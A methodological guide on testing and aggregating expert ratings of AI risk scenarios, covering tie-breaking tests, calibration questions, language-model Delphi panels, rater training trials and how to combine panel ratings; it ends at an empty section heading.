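A hidden repeat shows raters the same scenario twice, with harmless changes of wording. Repeats mainly measure reliability, but they also help to interpret results from known-order pairs. For example, if raters using ten levels put the two scenarios of a known-order pair on different levels 60% of the time, but do the same with repeats 55% of the time, the 60% is only weak evidence that they can tell the pair apart.

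If people see a scenario again after ten minutes, they remember their first answer, but if they see it again after many months, the world may have changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes an open repeat with a long gap, from a panel that answers AI questions every month. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, members gave probabilities that AI's impact by 2040 would reach each level of a ten-level scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The experts' average expected level rose by only 0.20, but 15% of participants went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. Some of that movement is probably noise and some of it a response to nine months of AI progress, but the two can't be separated in these data. A gap of one or two weeks, with plenty of other scenarios in between, avoids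 most of this problem.

### The tie-breaking test

To compare five levels with ten, the analyst can look at the known-order pairs that a rater tied on the five-level scale. On the ten-level scale, the rater will leave some of these ties in place and break others, in either the right or the wrong order. If the extra levels carry no information, a broken tie is as likely to come out right as wrong. The probability of getting at least c out of n right by guessing is then:

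p = Σ C(n, k) / 2ⁿ, summed from k = c to k = n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. Suppose the ten-level scale breaks 30 ties. If 18 are in the right order, p is about 0.18, so the result is compatible with guessing. If 22 are right, p is about 0.008, and guessing is a poor explanation. At least 20 must be right to meet the usual 5% threshold.

If raters order two thirds of broken ties correctly on average, they will get at least 20 of 30 right only about 58% of the time. An organiser who wants an 80% chance of detecting that level of skill needs nearly 60 broken ties. An inconclusive result from a small test therefore shouldn't count as proof that the finer levels are useless.

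The p-value also leaves out how many ties the finer scale failed to break. A simple remedy is to score every pair 1 for the right order, 0 for the wrong order and 0.5 for a tie. If 60 pairs tie on a five-level scale, they score 30 in total. If a ten-level scale breaks 30 of those ties and orders 22 of the 30 pairs correctly, the total rises to 37. With only 18 correct, it rises to 33.

If the panel uses the two scales in separate sessions, the ten-level scale may also reverse pairs that the five-level scale ordered correctly, and the analyst should count those as losses. Merging adjacent levels of the ten-level scale in pairs avoids the second session and can't produce reversals. However, the merged ratings may differ from those people would give on a real five-level scale.

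### Why thirty ties may not be thirty pieces of evidence

The formula assumes that each broken tie is an independent result. Suppose the 30 ties come from five raters who each judged the same six pairs, and all five always agree. If they get five of the six pairs right, the count is 25 out of 30 and p is about 0.0002. But because the raters always agree, there are only six independent results, and p for five out of six is about 0.11.

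Ties from the same rater are also related, because one careful person may give most of the correct answers. Neighbouring pairs on a ladder share a scenario, so one misleading sentence can spoil several pairs.

Resampling takes this into account. The analyst draws raters at random from the panel, with replacement, to form a new panel of the same size. The analyst does the same with the scenarios, keeping each ladder or pair whole, and then recalculates the share of ties broken in the right order. If more than 5% of several thousand repetitions give a share of one half or less, the data are still compatible with guessing. With only five raters and six pairs, even this method tends to understate the uncertainty, so having more of both helps.

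The estimates collected by Murray and colleagues show how much this can matter. Sorting the five experts' final answers for the first four tasks into levels 20 percentage points wide produces 17 ties. Levels 10 points wide break ten of these, all in the order of solve time. The simple formula gives a p of about 0.001. But all ten come from three people judging four tasks, which they saw in order of solve time and discussed with colleagues. Using the exact percentages breaks six more ties, four in the order of solve time and two against it. The data are consistent with 10-point levels having some value, but are far too limited to establish it.

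### Questions that resolve within months

The organiser needs calibration questions to check whether higher-rated events happen more often, because known-order pairs can't show this. The analyst can also use calibration questions to score individual experts. Many AI outcomes could be used, such as benchmark scores, company revenues or the number of incidents that a public database will record next quarter. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also includes questions on public opinion and on how much AI speeds up work.

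Researchers need to start with many more questions than they will be able to use. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, only 69 had resolved unambiguously.

Some calibration questions can be about ordinal risk ratings. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk levels during 2025. The median estimate was 30% that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would go from "medium" to "high", which it did. A similar question about persuasion was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. These questions test whether people can predict a company's rating, which isn't quite the same as predicting the risk.

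The same survey asked about benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low, but the forecasts put five of the six possible pairs of benchmarks in the right order, which is what matters for an ordinal scale. However, the starting scores put the same five pairs in the right order, so copying the old ranking would have done just as well. A panel needs to beat a simple rule like this before its success counts as evidence of skill.

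The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 resolved questions from the institute's 2022 tournament. Individual experts and superforecasters didn't beat rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend. Both groups also underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%.

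A later panel made a similar mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. Each problem changes the score by nearly seven points, so the score is a poor test of fine levels.

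Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that AI capabilities tend to rise together, so underestimating ten benchmarks could amount to a single large error. A test set should therefore also include questions about other things, such as laws, prices and incident counts.

### Language models as a trial panel

Scalable Delphi is a procedure for panels of language models. Each model plays a different expert, makes an estimate, reads the others' reasons and revises. The risks it estimates have no observable answer, so its developers check it in ways that resemble the test items above. The panel has to be accurate on questions with known answers, and its estimates have to improve as it receives more evidence. The developers also compare it with human panels, but treat agreement only as supporting evidence.

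The questions with known answers concerned how often AI models succeed on three cybersecurity benchmarks. Estimates correlated with results at 0.91 to 0.98, which is impressive but is little evidence that judges can use fine levels. In the model used earlier to compare scale lengths, a judge who made no errors but had only five levels would have a correlation of about 0.96 with the true values. When benchmarks range from very easy to very hard, correlations can be high without fine distinctions.

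On the malware questions from Murray and colleagues, a panel of GPT-5.1 models differed from one of the two human groups by 5 percentage points on average, while the human groups differed from each other by 16.6. The models disagreed most with the humans about the third task, whose solve time the experts distrusted. The models estimated 51–61%, and the humans 30–39%. A higher estimate fits the intended order of the tasks better, but the models may have reached it by accepting the doubtful solve time.

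An organiser might get more from such a panel by using it to find faults in the test items. In one exercise the developers asked about the ransom from a successful attack. The background material said that 30% of victims pay, and that the amount paid is $550,000. Most of the models started from $165,000, the average over all victims, instead of $550,000. Saying explicitly which quantity was meant fixed the problem. People can make the same mistake, so it's better to find it before twenty experts have spent an afternoon on the question.

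Model panels can't replace the raters in the tie-breaking test. After discussion, different personas on the same model differed by only 0.5 percentage points per task, so using five personas is much closer to having one rater than five.

### Does near-term skill carry over?

The 2022 tournament gives some support to the objection that near-term skill may not carry over to catastrophes. Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks, so forecasting records couldn't settle who was right about extinction. But nobody knows which long-term estimates were correct, so the result doesn't show that near-term skill is irrelevant. The groups of participants also differed little in accuracy, which makes any relationship hard to find.

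AI forecasters provide more direct evidence that skill on one kind of question may not carry over to another. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no significant difference between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems on ordinary questions. But according to Astral Codex Ten, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if X happens, how likely is Y?") than on ordinary ones. Judging a benchmark score and judging an engineered pandemic differ more than these two kinds of short-term question do, so skill could fade there too.

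Near-term questions can still help in choosing a scale, because experts have far more evidence about next year's benchmarks than about catastrophes. If they can't separate ten levels on the benchmarks, they're unlikely to do so where evidence is scarce. Failure is therefore a good reason to keep the shorter scale, while success only means that the longer one is still worth testing. The organiser can also write known-order pairs about catastrophes to test the scale there directly, but these can't show that the panel ranks different catastrophes correctly.

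Simulations may eventually provide pairs of scenarios whose order is known and whose gaps have been measured. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it many times. They can then observe how often each outcome occurs instead of assuming an order. However, a game is easier to judge than the real world.

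### Asking which of two scenarios is worse

Instead of adding levels, the organiser can show raters two scenarios and ask which is riskier. This avoids a weakness of direct ratings, which, as *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) points out, can drift between people and even between days for the same person. A common way to turn the answers into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each scenario a strength:

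probability that raters choose A over B = a / (a + b)

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, raters should choose A 75% of the time. The strengths can differ by any amount, so the ranking can be finer than any fixed set of levels.

In experiments in other fields, comparisons have mostly worked better than ratings. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), people judging computer-generated gestures agreed with one another more when they compared pairs than when they rated gestures, and each judgement took 25 seconds instead of 31. But the rankings from the two methods were only moderately correlated, so the choice of method also affected the ranking itself. In *Analysis of Pleasantness Evoked by Various Airborne Ultrasound Tactile Stimuli* (2023), comparisons revealed small differences that ratings alone had missed.

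The closest evidence on fine distinctions comes from language models. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), models predicted people's emotional reactions to news items. A scale built from pairwise comparisons by five models matched the human order more often than direct scores from 1 to 7. The advantage was 1.7 to 4.9 percentage points for items that people had rated one level apart. This gain is modest, and none of these experiments involved experts judging risks.

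The number of comparisons also grows quickly. Comparing every pair of n scenarios takes n(n − 1)/2 judgements, so the ten paintings in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016) required 45. Thirty scenarios require 435, or about three hours at 25 seconds each, and a page of text takes longer to judge than a gesture. Sorting the scenarios into five levels first, then comparing only those that share a level, requires fewer comparisons. If the thirty scenarios are evenly spread across the levels, it takes 75.

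The initial ratings are still necessary, because comparisons alone can't show whether the worst scenario is a disaster or a nuisance. Comparisons are also harder to test, because any rater can spot the difference between two versions of one scam when they are side by side. The known-order pairs therefore need different settings, and the organiser has to swap those settings between raters.

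## Training raters and checking what the training changed

The organiser can train the raters before showing them any test scenarios. Calibration training teaches people to state probabilities that match how often they turn out to be right. Frame-of-reference training teaches a panel to use each level of the scale in the same way. Both can improve ratings, but sometimes raters learn to label scenarios better without getting any better at telling them apart. That improvement is useful, but it doesn't justify adding more levels to the scale.

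### A calibration session

A session starts with practice questions whose answers the trainer knows, preferably from the raters' own field. A rater might judge whether a public database recorded more AI incidents last quarter than the quarter before, and state how sure they are. If the answer is a quantity, the rater instead gives a range, such as one they are 90% sure contains last year's average ransom payment.

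The trainer then groups the answers by stated confidence and counts how many were right. Suppose a rater was 90% sure of each of 20 answers and got 13 right. A well-calibrated rater would get 13 or fewer right in only about one in 400 such sets, so this rater is almost certainly overconfident. Getting 16 right would be only weak evidence of overconfidence, because a well-calibrated rater would get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time.

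Next, the trainer shows the raters how to start from a base rate. To estimate the chance that a company will delay its next model for safety reasons, a rater can choose a reference class (a set of similar past cases), such as the last 20 major releases. If companies delayed 3 of them, the rater starts at 15% and adjusts only for reasons specific to the new model. The trainer ends the session with new questions, because raters might do better on the old ones just by remembering the answers.

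One training session may be enough to improve raters' calibration. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) describes a 1980 experiment in which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions and discussed the results with each person for 5 to 10 minutes. Calibration clearly improved, and most of the improvement seems to have come from the first session.

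### Rating worked cases together

Frame-of-reference training comes from workplace appraisals, where it helps managers agree on what good and poor performance look like. A risk panel can do this training with worked cases. The trainer goes through the scale's anchors, and then everyone rates a short case alone. A case might describe criminals who use a chatbot to write ransomware, a hospital that loses its computers for three days, and two patients who probably die because of the delay.

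Suppose four raters give this case 2, 2, 3 and 4 on a severity scale where level 2 means 1 to 99 deaths. The rater who chose 4 was imagining the ransomware spreading to every hospital in the country. The rater who chose 3 had included patients who might die later because their operations were delayed. The trainer explains that the anchor refers to the most likely number of deaths within a month, so the reference rating is 2. If several people misread the anchor in the same way, the organiser should probably rewrite it. The panel then rates new cases to test whether the discussion also changed how they rate other cases.

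A panel can also learn to agree on a wrong rule, so the organiser should judge the training by how well raters do on known-order pairs, whose order doesn't depend on the trainer's opinion. The worked cases shouldn't resemble these pairs too closely, or raters may just remember the answers.

### Why better calibration doesn't justify more levels

Suppose a rater sorts 200 scenarios into five levels, with 40 on each, and a year later the organiser counts how many happened. The organiser also asked the rater what probability each level stood for, once before calibration training and once after:

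| Level | Happened | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 40 (10%) | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 8 of 40 (20%) | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 12 of 40 (30%) | 50% | 30% |
| 4 | 18 of 40 (45%) | 80% | 45% |
| 5 | 18 of 40 (45%) | 95% | 45% |
| **Calibration error** | | 0.083 | 0 |
| **Resolution** | | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.274 | 0.191 |

Before training, the rater had a worse Brier score than the 0.21 they would have got by giving every scenario 30%. Training made the rater's calibration perfect and cut the Brier score by almost a third. But every scenario is still on the level where the rater first put it, so resolution hasn't changed.

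The table also shows that scenarios on level 5 happened no more often than those on level 4, so merging the two levels would lose nothing. An organiser who saw only the better Brier score might decide that the rater was ready for ten levels, even though the rater couldn't make full use of five.

The same is true of severity ratings, which have no probabilities attached. If a trainer tells a harsh rater to lower every rating by one level, the 5s become 4s, the 4s become 3s, and their order stays the same. The order changes only at the bottom of the scale, where the 2s become 1s and can no longer be told apart from the items already rated 1.

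The one exception arises when raters divide the scenarios between them. Suppose Ann rates everything two levels higher than Ben does. She gives a 4 to a scenario that he would have given a 2, and he gives a 3 to a worse scenario, so the combined list ranks them in the wrong order. If training lowers Ann's ratings by two levels, the order becomes correct, although neither rater has become better at telling scenarios apart. Having everyone rate every scenario avoids the problem, because Ann's extra two levels then raise every scenario's average equally.

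Rewarding raters for calibration alone may even make their ratings less useful, since giving all 200 scenarios 30% would also reduce the calibration error to zero. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that calibration measures can penalise useful forecasting.

### Feedback on judgement and lessons about the subject

Stone and Opel tested whether different kinds of training improve calibration and resolution (which they call discrimination). They showed 100 slides of artworks, at five a minute, to 84 students who knew little about art. For each slide, the students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two periods, using 11 levels from 0% to 100%. Half the slides were hard, meaning only 30% to 70% of an earlier group had chosen the right period.

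One group then received feedback on their performance. Each student got a graph showing how often events had happened at each level they had used, and a few minutes of advice, mainly to avoid extreme probabilities without good reason. Another group heard a 30-minute lecture on how to recognise art from each period and practised on 20 slides. A control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides. These were the results for the hard ones:

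| Group | Overconfidence, before → after (percentage points) | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance feedback | 18.8 → 10.6 | 0.095 → 0.067 | 0.048 → 0.039 |
| Art lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 | 0.094 → 0.090 | 0.054 → 0.092 |
| No training | 18.8 → 16.8 | 0.094 → 0.093 | 0.055 → 0.056 |

Overconfidence here is average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers. Feedback reduced it by about 8 points but did not improve resolution. The lecture raised resolution by about 70%, and correct answers from 57% to 71%, but left the students' overall overconfidence unchanged. On the easy slides, it raised their overconfidence from 4 points to 11, which suggests that they overestimated how much they had learned.

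Feedback had a modest effect, and its advantage over no training only just reached statistical significance on the hard slides. On the easy slides, the control group's resolution also improved, from 0.112 to 0.135, without any training. Comparing the lecture group only with its own earlier scores would therefore have overstated the lecture's effect.

The feedback group became less overconfident by relying on fewer levels, which matters for the choice of scale. After the training, which improved their calibration, they rarely used 0% or 100%, and most of their answers fell between 30% and 70%.

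Giving people feedback on their resolution doesn't seem to help much either. In a 1992 study by Benson and Önkal, also described by Stone and Opel, people predicting football results didn't improve on any measure after receiving this feedback. That isn't surprising, since people can learn that they are failing to distinguish winners from losers without learning what to look for.

An earlier study by Sharp, Cutler and Penrod found better resolution after feedback, but Stone and Opel suspect a statistical artefact. The feedback may have encouraged people to use more levels, which can raise measured resolution without any gain in skill.

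For an AI risk panel, the equivalent of the art lecture is a briefing on, for example, how attacks on hospitals unfold and which defences stop them. But the lecturer knew which features distinguish a medieval sculpture from a classical one, while nobody knows as surely which features make an AI catastrophe more likely. A briefing might therefore make raters more confident without making them more accurate. Something similar happened in a 1965 study by Oskamp, where clinical psychologists and students answered questions about a man named Joseph Kidd. As they read more about him, their confidence rose much more than their accuracy.

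### The Good Judgment Project's trials

The Good Judgment Project tested training on questions more like those a risk panel faces. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers two years and 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The project randomly assigned volunteers to training or no training. The most effective version of the training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look for reference classes, average estimates from several sources, and watch for overconfidence and neglected base rates.

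This training improved both calibration and resolution. The evidence was stronger for resolution (p below 0.001 in both years) than for calibration (about 0.04 in the first year and just under 0.05 in the second). Reference classes could explain why the result differs from Stone and Opel's. Looking up how often similar events have happened gives a forecaster new information about the question, as the art lecture did, whereas a graph of past hit rates doesn't.

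Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the training through four years of tournaments. It never took more than an hour, and trained forecasters had better average Brier scores every year:

| Year | No training | Probability training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

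(The tournament's scores run from 0 to 2, so on yes-or-no questions they are twice as large as those in the earlier examples.)

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick which of the ten principles they had used for a forecast. Those who ticked "comparison classes" (reference classes) had the best scores, but they ticked it in only 580 of 6,714 explanations. They may also have been better forecasters anyway, or have picked questions with an obvious comparison.

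The main weakness of these trials is that forecasters could choose which questions to answer. They could also choose when to answer, and a question usually gets easier as its deadline approaches. Hauenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, reanalysed the first two years with a model that separates forecasting ability from these choices. Once they controlled for these choices, the effects of training and teamwork on ability shrank, largely disappeared or in some cases reversed.

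In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers replies that choosing questions and timing forecasts well are skills an accurate forecaster needs. She proposes a joint trial in which everyone answers the same questions within the same period.

She may well be right about tournaments, but the members of a risk panel usually all rate the same scenarios on the same afternoon, so they can't use those skills or return to a question later. In the first year, trained forecasters made 1.58 forecasts per question, compared with 1.35 for the untrained, and Chang and colleagues found that this extra practice accounted for part of their advantage. The same training would therefore probably help a panel less than the tournament scores suggest.

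### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues' *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021) used the tournament data to estimate how training and the project's other methods improved forecasts. In its model, bias is a systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is the part of the variation in forecasts that correlates with the outcomes, and noise is the rest. Noise therefore includes mistakes that a rater would repeat the next week, if they're unrelated to the outcome.

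They illustrate the model with a game in which a researcher flips a fair coin twice and players estimate the probability of two heads. A player who sees only the first flip should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. Another player sees the first flip and an unrelated coin, which they mistake for the second flip. This player says 100% if both show heads and 0% otherwise. These forecasts have a variance of 0.1875, but only 0.0625 of that varies with the outcome, so the noise is 0.125.

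Training could remove this noise by teaching the player to ignore the unrelated coin. Feedback on hit rates would also remove it, without correcting the mistake. The player would learn that two heads come up half the time after a forecast of 100%, and one time in six after a forecast of 0%, and would start saying 50% and 17% instead:

| Player | Forecasts | Noise | Information | Calibration error | Resolution |
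|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misled by the unrelated coin | 0% or 100% | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.083 | 0.021 |
| Still misled, but relabels | 17% or 50% | 0 | 0.021 | 0 | 0.021 |
| Ignores the unrelated coin | 0% or 50% | 0 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.063 |

Noise falls to zero whether the player stops looking at the wrong coin or the labels are changed, but resolution triples only in the first case. Relabelling also removes two thirds of the information. In this model, less noise is therefore evidence of better ordering only if information hasn't fallen as well.

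Satopää and colleagues found that training worked mainly by reducing noise, although its designers had meant it to correct biases. Teamwork and grouping the best forecasters together also helped mainly by reducing noise. The blog Commoncog quotes Satopää as saying, about an earlier version of the analysis, that only teamwork reduced bias and that training did not increase information. *Forecasting Accuracy*, a summary of the published paper on the blog Entropic Thoughts, calls the effect of training on noise small.

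Mellers and colleagues measured higher resolution in trained forecasters, which suggests that these forecasters did more than relabel the same judgements. The doubts about question choice apply to this result too.

Averaging a panel's ratings also reduces noise, and Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely in this way. If twenty raters make independent errors, their average is much less noisy than any one rating, so training to reduce noise adds less than it would for a panel of three. Training is more valuable if it corrects mistakes that most of the raters share, because averaging doesn't remove them.

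### Running a training trial

Stone and Opel's students judged paintings and the Good Judgment Project's volunteers forecast political events, so an organiser can't assume that either result holds for AI risk ratings. A randomised trial on the panel itself is a better guide. The organiser picks half the raters at random for training and gives the others an unrelated task of the same length, and both groups read the same anchors.

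Afterwards, all the raters judge the same new scenarios, including known-order pairs and calibration questions. Each rater uses five levels for half the pairs and ten levels for the other half, and the organiser swaps the halves between raters so that neither scale gets the easier pairs. The analyst scores the pairs as before, with half a point for a tie, and uses the calibration questions to measure calibration error. Here are some invented results:

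| Group | Calibration error | Average pair score, five levels | Average pair score, ten levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Trained, result A | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Trained, result B | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Trained, result C | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

In result A, the trained raters have only learned to relabel. In result B, they order scenarios better, but ten levels add no more for them than for the untrained raters, so the organiser should keep the training and the shorter scale. In result C, ten levels add 0.06 for trained raters and 0.01 for untrained ones, which suggests that training made the extra levels useful. Calibration error is the same in all three results, so it can't be used to distinguish between them.

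The trial needs many raters. If each person judges 20 pairs on each scale, chance alone gives their pair scores a standard deviation of about 0.10. Even if all raters are equally skilled, the organiser needs about 44 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.06 advantage of trained raters on five levels. Detecting the extra 0.05 that trained raters gain from ten levels in result C requires about 125 people in each group.

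Few organisations can recruit 250 experts on AI risk. Using 80 pairs per scale would cut the requirement to about 31 people in each group, but each person would have to rate 320 scenarios. Several panels that use the same anchors and training could pool their results instead. An organiser with only twenty raters can still run the trial, but shouldn't treat a small advantage for the ten-level scale as a reason to switch to it.

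## Collecting and combining the panel's ratings

After training, the raters rate the real scenarios. The organiser has to decide when they may see one another's ratings and how to combine the 25 ratings of each scenario into one result. Both decisions affect the choice of scale, because an average of many whole-number ratings can show differences that no single rater could express.

### Running a round

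Suppose the panel rates the severity of an AI-assisted attack on a regional power grid from 1 to 5. Each rater first records a rating and a reason alone, such as "4, because hospital generators run out of fuel after about three days". The organiser shows everyone the ratings and reasons without names. The raters discuss the differences, and each privately enters a final rating, which may be unchanged. The analyst then combines the final ratings.

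Organisers differ in what they show panellists between rounds. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* mentions medians, ranges, frequency tables and each person's own earlier answer. Some organisers pass on every comment, others only those from people who rated an item unusually high or low. A full table of ratings is safer than a median alone, because a median of 3 can mean that everyone chose 3 or that the panel split evenly between 1 and 5.

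Two well-known procedures follow roughly this order. Dalkey and Helmer developed the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. As *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing outcomes for medical trials, explains, Delphi participants don't communicate directly, so dominant individuals have less influence. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi that adds a discussion. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, describe how it works:

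| | Delphi | IDEA |
|---|---|---|
| Private ratings first | Yes | Yes |
| Contact between raters | Anonymous summaries only | Discussion in a workshop or by email |
| Number of rounds | Two or more | Two |
| Usual result | Final mean, median or percentage agreement | Average of the second-round estimates |

For quantities, experts using IDEA often answer four questions, giving the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and then their confidence that the range contains the true value. Hemming and colleagues cite earlier research in which this format reduced overconfidence compared with asking for ranges at a fixed confidence level.

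The protocol did well in a test with known answers. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked experts to predict monitoring results for the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral would be bleached at a given site. The 58 people who finished both rounds worked in eight groups and answered 13 questions. Pooled estimates almost always beat individual ones, and the discussion removed ambiguities and improved the final estimates. Some of that improvement may have come from thinking about the questions twice.

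Discussion is likely to help a risk panel when its members have misread an anchor or pictured different attacks. If most of the panel works for one senior member, Delphi's anonymity may matter more.

### Why the first ratings are worth keeping

Agreement usually rises between rounds, but this doesn't show whether the final answers are any better. The *7th SOSORT consensus paper*, on treating curvature of the spine, describes a belief that a Delphi group will converge on the "correct" answer. In *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, the number of statements that drew some disagreement fell from seven to two over three rounds, and by the third round everyone agreed with the statement that had been most disputed in the first.

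Suppose five raters give the power grid scenario 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. After learning that the median is 3, they change their ratings to 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4. The standard deviation drops from 1.14 to 0.45, and the mean moves from 3.4 to 3.2. The ratings alone don't show whether the mean has become more accurate. It has if the correct level is 3, but not if the correct level is 5, in which case the rater who knew most about power grids may have given up the right answer.

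The organiser therefore needs to keep the ratings given before the feedback. The reliability tests in the next section require independent ratings, and raters can't provide them once they have seen everyone else's answers. Keeping both rounds also lets the analyst compare their accuracy on calibration questions. Recording why people changed their ratings helps too, because noticing that the backup system also fails is a better reason to change a rating than seeing that everyone else chose 3.

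People who drop out can also create false agreement. In the study of disputed statements, two participants who disagreed with one statement didn't answer the second round, so agreement with it looked higher than it was. Comparing only the people who answered both rounds avoids this problem.

### How averaging produces intermediate values

Random errors can let a panel's average separate two scenarios that belong on the same level. How well this works depends on how noisy the raters are and where the scenarios lie on the scale. For example, level 3 on a five-level scale might cover true severities from 2.5 to 3.5.

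This table shows the average rating from a very large panel whose errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Noise is the standard deviation of one rater's error, in levels:

| Noise | True value 3.1 | True value 3.4 | True value 4.8 | True value 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.25 | 3.05 | 3.34 | 4.88 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.10 | 3.40 | 4.72 | 4.95 |
| 1 | 3.10 | 3.38 | 4.51 | 4.75 |

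Once the noise in individual ratings reaches about half a level, the panel's average recovers values in the middle of the scale almost exactly. The average is less accurate at the ends, because on a five-level scale nobody can give a 6 to balance a mistaken 4. Scenarios with true values of 4.8 and 5.3 still come out in the right order, but the gap between them shrinks by half or more. If the worst scenarios all end up in the top level, adding a level above it will help more than splitting every level in two.

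Rounding to whole levels adds about 1/12 to the variance of each rating, and rounding to half levels adds about 1/48. With noise of 1, each rating then has a variance of about 1.083 on five levels and 1.021 on ten. Moving 25 raters to ten levels therefore improves the average about as much as adding one or two raters, or about six if the noise is 0.5. Both figures assume that the longer scale doesn't make the raters noisier.

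Finer levels are easiest to justify for a small panel of very consistent raters, because averaging already gives a larger, noisier panel most of the same benefit.

### Errors that raters share

An average with two decimal places isn't necessarily accurate to two decimal places. If each rating has a standard deviation of 1 level and the errors are independent, the standard error of the average (its typical distance from the true value) is:

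standard error = σ / √n = 1 / √25 = 0.2

Here σ is the standard deviation of one rating, and n is the number of raters. But experts on AI risk read many of the same papers and may share the same mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between two raters' errors, the formula becomes:

standard error = σ × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n)

With a correlation of 0.2, the standard error is √(5.8 / 25), or about 0.48. The 25 raters then give the same precision as about 4.3 independent ones. Recruiting more people hardly helps, since even an infinite panel would have a standard error of about 0.45. Discussion can also increase the correlation, which is another reason to keep the first ratings.

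The damage is smaller if the panel only wants to know which of two scenarios is worse. Each rating can be broken down like this:

rating = true value + shared error on all scenarios + shared error on this scenario + individual error

If an alarming report leads every panellist to rate every scenario half a level too high, the error cancels when the analyst subtracts one scenario's average from the other's. But if every panellist wrongly believes that the grid has no manual backup, only the grid scenario's rating rises, and the error stays in the comparison.

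With the same 25 raters and a correlation of 0.2, the standard error of the difference between two scenarios' mean ratings is about 0.25 if the shared error affects both scenarios equally. It is about 0.68 if each scenario has its own shared error and the two are unrelated. A gap of half a level is fairly good evidence of a real difference in the first case but very weak evidence in the second. Even an error that affects both scenarios may not cancel near the top of the scale, where raters have no room to go higher.

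The value of 0.2 is only an example. The analyst can estimate the real correlation by using calibration questions, subtracting the right answers from the experts' answers, and checking whether the experts' errors go in the same direction.

### Mean, median or all the ratings

The choice of summary can hide distinctions that the panel made. Here are 25 ratings of three scenarios:

| Scenario | Ratings | Median | Mean | Share rating it 4 or 5 |
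|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 threes, 1 four | 3 | 3.04 | 4% |
| B | 13 threes, 12 fours | 3 | 3.48 | 48% |
| C | 12 ones, 1 three, 12 fives | 3 | 3.00 | 48% |

The median is 3 for all three. With an odd number of raters, the median is always a whole level, so it loses the intermediate values that averaging recovers. But one careless or strategic rater can't easily move it.

The mean separates A from B, but it treats the levels as equally spaced. If the levels are instead named 1, 2, 3, 10 and 100, as in the first section, the means become 3.28 for A, 6.36 for B and 48.6 for C, so scenario C moves from the lowest mean to the highest even though nobody has changed a rating.

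The full distribution shows which comparisons depend on the spacing between levels. For every level, at least as many raters placed B at or above it as placed A there, so B's mean will be at least as high as A's under any numbering that keeps the levels in order. The order of B and C does depend on the spacing, because more raters gave B at least a 3, but more gave C a 5. Anyone who ranks one above the other has to decide how much worse a 5 is than a 4. Publishing the number of raters at each level lets readers decide this themselves and shows them that the panel disagreed about C.

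### Giving better experts more weight

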